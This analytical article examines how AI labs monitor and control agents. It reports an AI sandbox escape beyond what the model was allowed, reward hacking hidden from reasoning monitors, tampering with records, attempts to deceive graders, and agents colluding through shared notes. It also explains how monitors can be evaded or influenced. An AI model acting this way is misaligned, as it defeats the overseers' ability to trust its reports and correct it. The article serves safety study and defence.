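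Exercises also provide some evidence. In April and June 2025, IST ran simulations of a fast-moving loss of control at an AI lab and reported that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Simulation results depend heavily on how the organisers write the scenario, although these exercises did give participants a deadline.

### Actions per hour

Hugging Face's investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, IST reports. The average rate is

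17,600 ÷ (4.5 × 24) ≈ 163 actions an hour

At that rate, about 80 actions occur in 30 minutes, 160 in an hour, and more than 450 in the 2 hours and 48 minutes of Rein's example. Whoever stops the agents will have to find, and perhaps reverse, dozens or hundreds of later actions as well as the one that triggered the alert. A lab should include that clean-up in its response plan.

The calculation doesn't show that 30 minutes is too slow. That depends on how quickly a loss occurs, and the number of actions is a poor guide to this. Eighty failed login attempts may do no harm, while a single command can copy a secret.

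The peak rate was probably well above the average of 163, because OpenAI dates the intrusion itself to 11–13 July, a shorter period than Hugging Face's timeline. The count excludes whatever the investigators couldn't recover and most of what the agents did on OpenAI's own systems.

One person who spent 22 seconds on each recovered action could have read them all as they happened, although understanding them would have been harder. About 700 agents took part in the attack, with roughly 25 recovered actions each. The main difficulty was knowing which activity to watch among everything else that OpenAI's agents were doing.

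A single agent may leave reviewers more time to respond. IST describes another OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could publish its results, although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. If a monitor had flagged the search at the start, a review 30 minutes later would have begun about halfway through the search.

### When training makes the reasoning less informative

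All these times hold only if the monitor gets a useful signal. Much of that signal is the reasoning that models write before they act. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

The penalty mostly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

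If the 26% is taken as the increase in shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10%, although the total had risen by a quarter. Searching for suspicious words would have shown an even larger apparent improvement. The feedback became less accurate in a way that would reassure the people relying on it.

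In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But both results come from small-scale work outside Google's production models, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

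A standard control structure would correctly show the model's reasoning as feedback to the monitor and training as a control action on the model. But it could easily miss that training may change the feedback as well as the model's behaviour. This can happen if anything used in training has access to what the monitor reads, so the analyst also has to check for such access.

Like Google, Anthropic has had a problem with exposing reasoning to grading pressure, which Mowshowitz's commentary lists among the issues in Anthropic's August report. When Anthropic later added a monitor to some of its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

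For now, the records still seem informative. OpenAI found that the models behind the July attack reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the program that graded them. The models sometimes tampered with their own records, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

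Rein agrees that current models are relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, but argues that labs shouldn't depend on this. He wants labs to treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and to protect the tools that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system. In STAMP's terms, the feedback channel would itself become something the lab has to control.

### METR's review of Anthropic

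In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This is weak reassurance for anyone relying on the control structure. If people are safe because the agent can't yet do much damage, the next model could make them less safe even if the safeguards stay the same. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

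They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A control structure built from published documents, like the one by Carlucci and colleagues, therefore probably makes monitoring look somewhat better than it is.

The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't test the monitors or measure their miss rate, so their doubts are informed judgements. They expect to work under different terms in future, which might allow them to measure it.

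### Agents that influence one another

If a monitor is also an AI agent, the agents it watches might influence it. Messages from other agents helped draw the July agents away from their tasks. OpenAI found hints of how such influence can begin when it reviewed records of its models' training. Agents had written notes into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they weren't alone and could use the same service to collaborate.

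OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool, where cooperating with other agents helps. It is expanding its training and tests to make models harder to manipulate through unverified channels.

The agents in these records were doing tasks, not checking other agents' work, so the records don't show that a monitor would also go along with cheating. But they give labs a reason to test for it.

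The safety of a second check is commonly estimated by multiplying the worker's cheating rate by the monitor's failure rate, which gives the wrong answer if the worker can influence the monitor. As an invented example, suppose a worker cheats on 2% of jobs and a monitor, on its own, would go along with 2% of cheats. If the two are independent, a cheat gets past the monitor in 0.04% of jobs, or 4 in 10,000. But if seeing the worker cheat makes the monitor 40% likely to go along with it, the figure is 0.8%, or 80 in 10,000. The second check is still worth having, but it lets through 20 times as many cheats as it would if the two were independent.

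The real effect could be much smaller, because a monitor has different instructions from a worker and may be harder to influence. A lab could measure the effect by having monitors judge the same work with and without seeing other agents' cheats. Until a lab does this, an analyst shouldn't multiply the error rates of a worker and its monitor as if they were unrelated, especially when both run on the same model.

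Blocking a cheat prevents one bad result, but other agents may still copy the attempt if they can see it, much as agents on 19 July reused material that earlier agents had left behind. The lab should remove the blocked attempt from any shared files or messages and check the agents that have already read it. An ordinary diagram wouldn't prompt anyone to do this, because it often shows arrows only between controllers and agents.

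### What machine monitors do well

Human monitoring still isn't a realistic alternative. Nobody could read all of a large lab's agent sessions. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. At thirty a week, human review would have taken almost 6,000 years. Automated monitoring also avoids the loss of concentration that affects people after half an hour, and in Rein's example it raised an alert within 15 minutes.

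Some automated monitors can stop a harmful action before it happens. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding product, a second model checks any command that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. Because the agent has to wait for this check, the lab doesn't have to respond faster than the agent acts.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tried the auto-review model on records of agents involved in the July attack. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. That may be enough to catch an attack that takes many steps. If the reviewer flagged only 60% of dangerous actions and its misses were unrelated, an attack that needed five of them would have a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. The misses may well be related, though, if the reviewer tends to overlook a particular kind of action.

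The test also lacks a figure for false alarms. A reviewer that objected to everything would have flagged every dangerous action in July, but engineers would soon have switched it off. To judge how useful auto-review is, OpenAI would also need to run it on ordinary research work and on attacks that nobody had studied beforehand.

People still have to respond to a flag, and in Rein's example their response took most of the time. OpenAI is now working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This would limit the delay but would sometimes end a harmless test. For most tests, that would waste a few hours of computing, which is minor compared with the consequences of letting the run continue in July.
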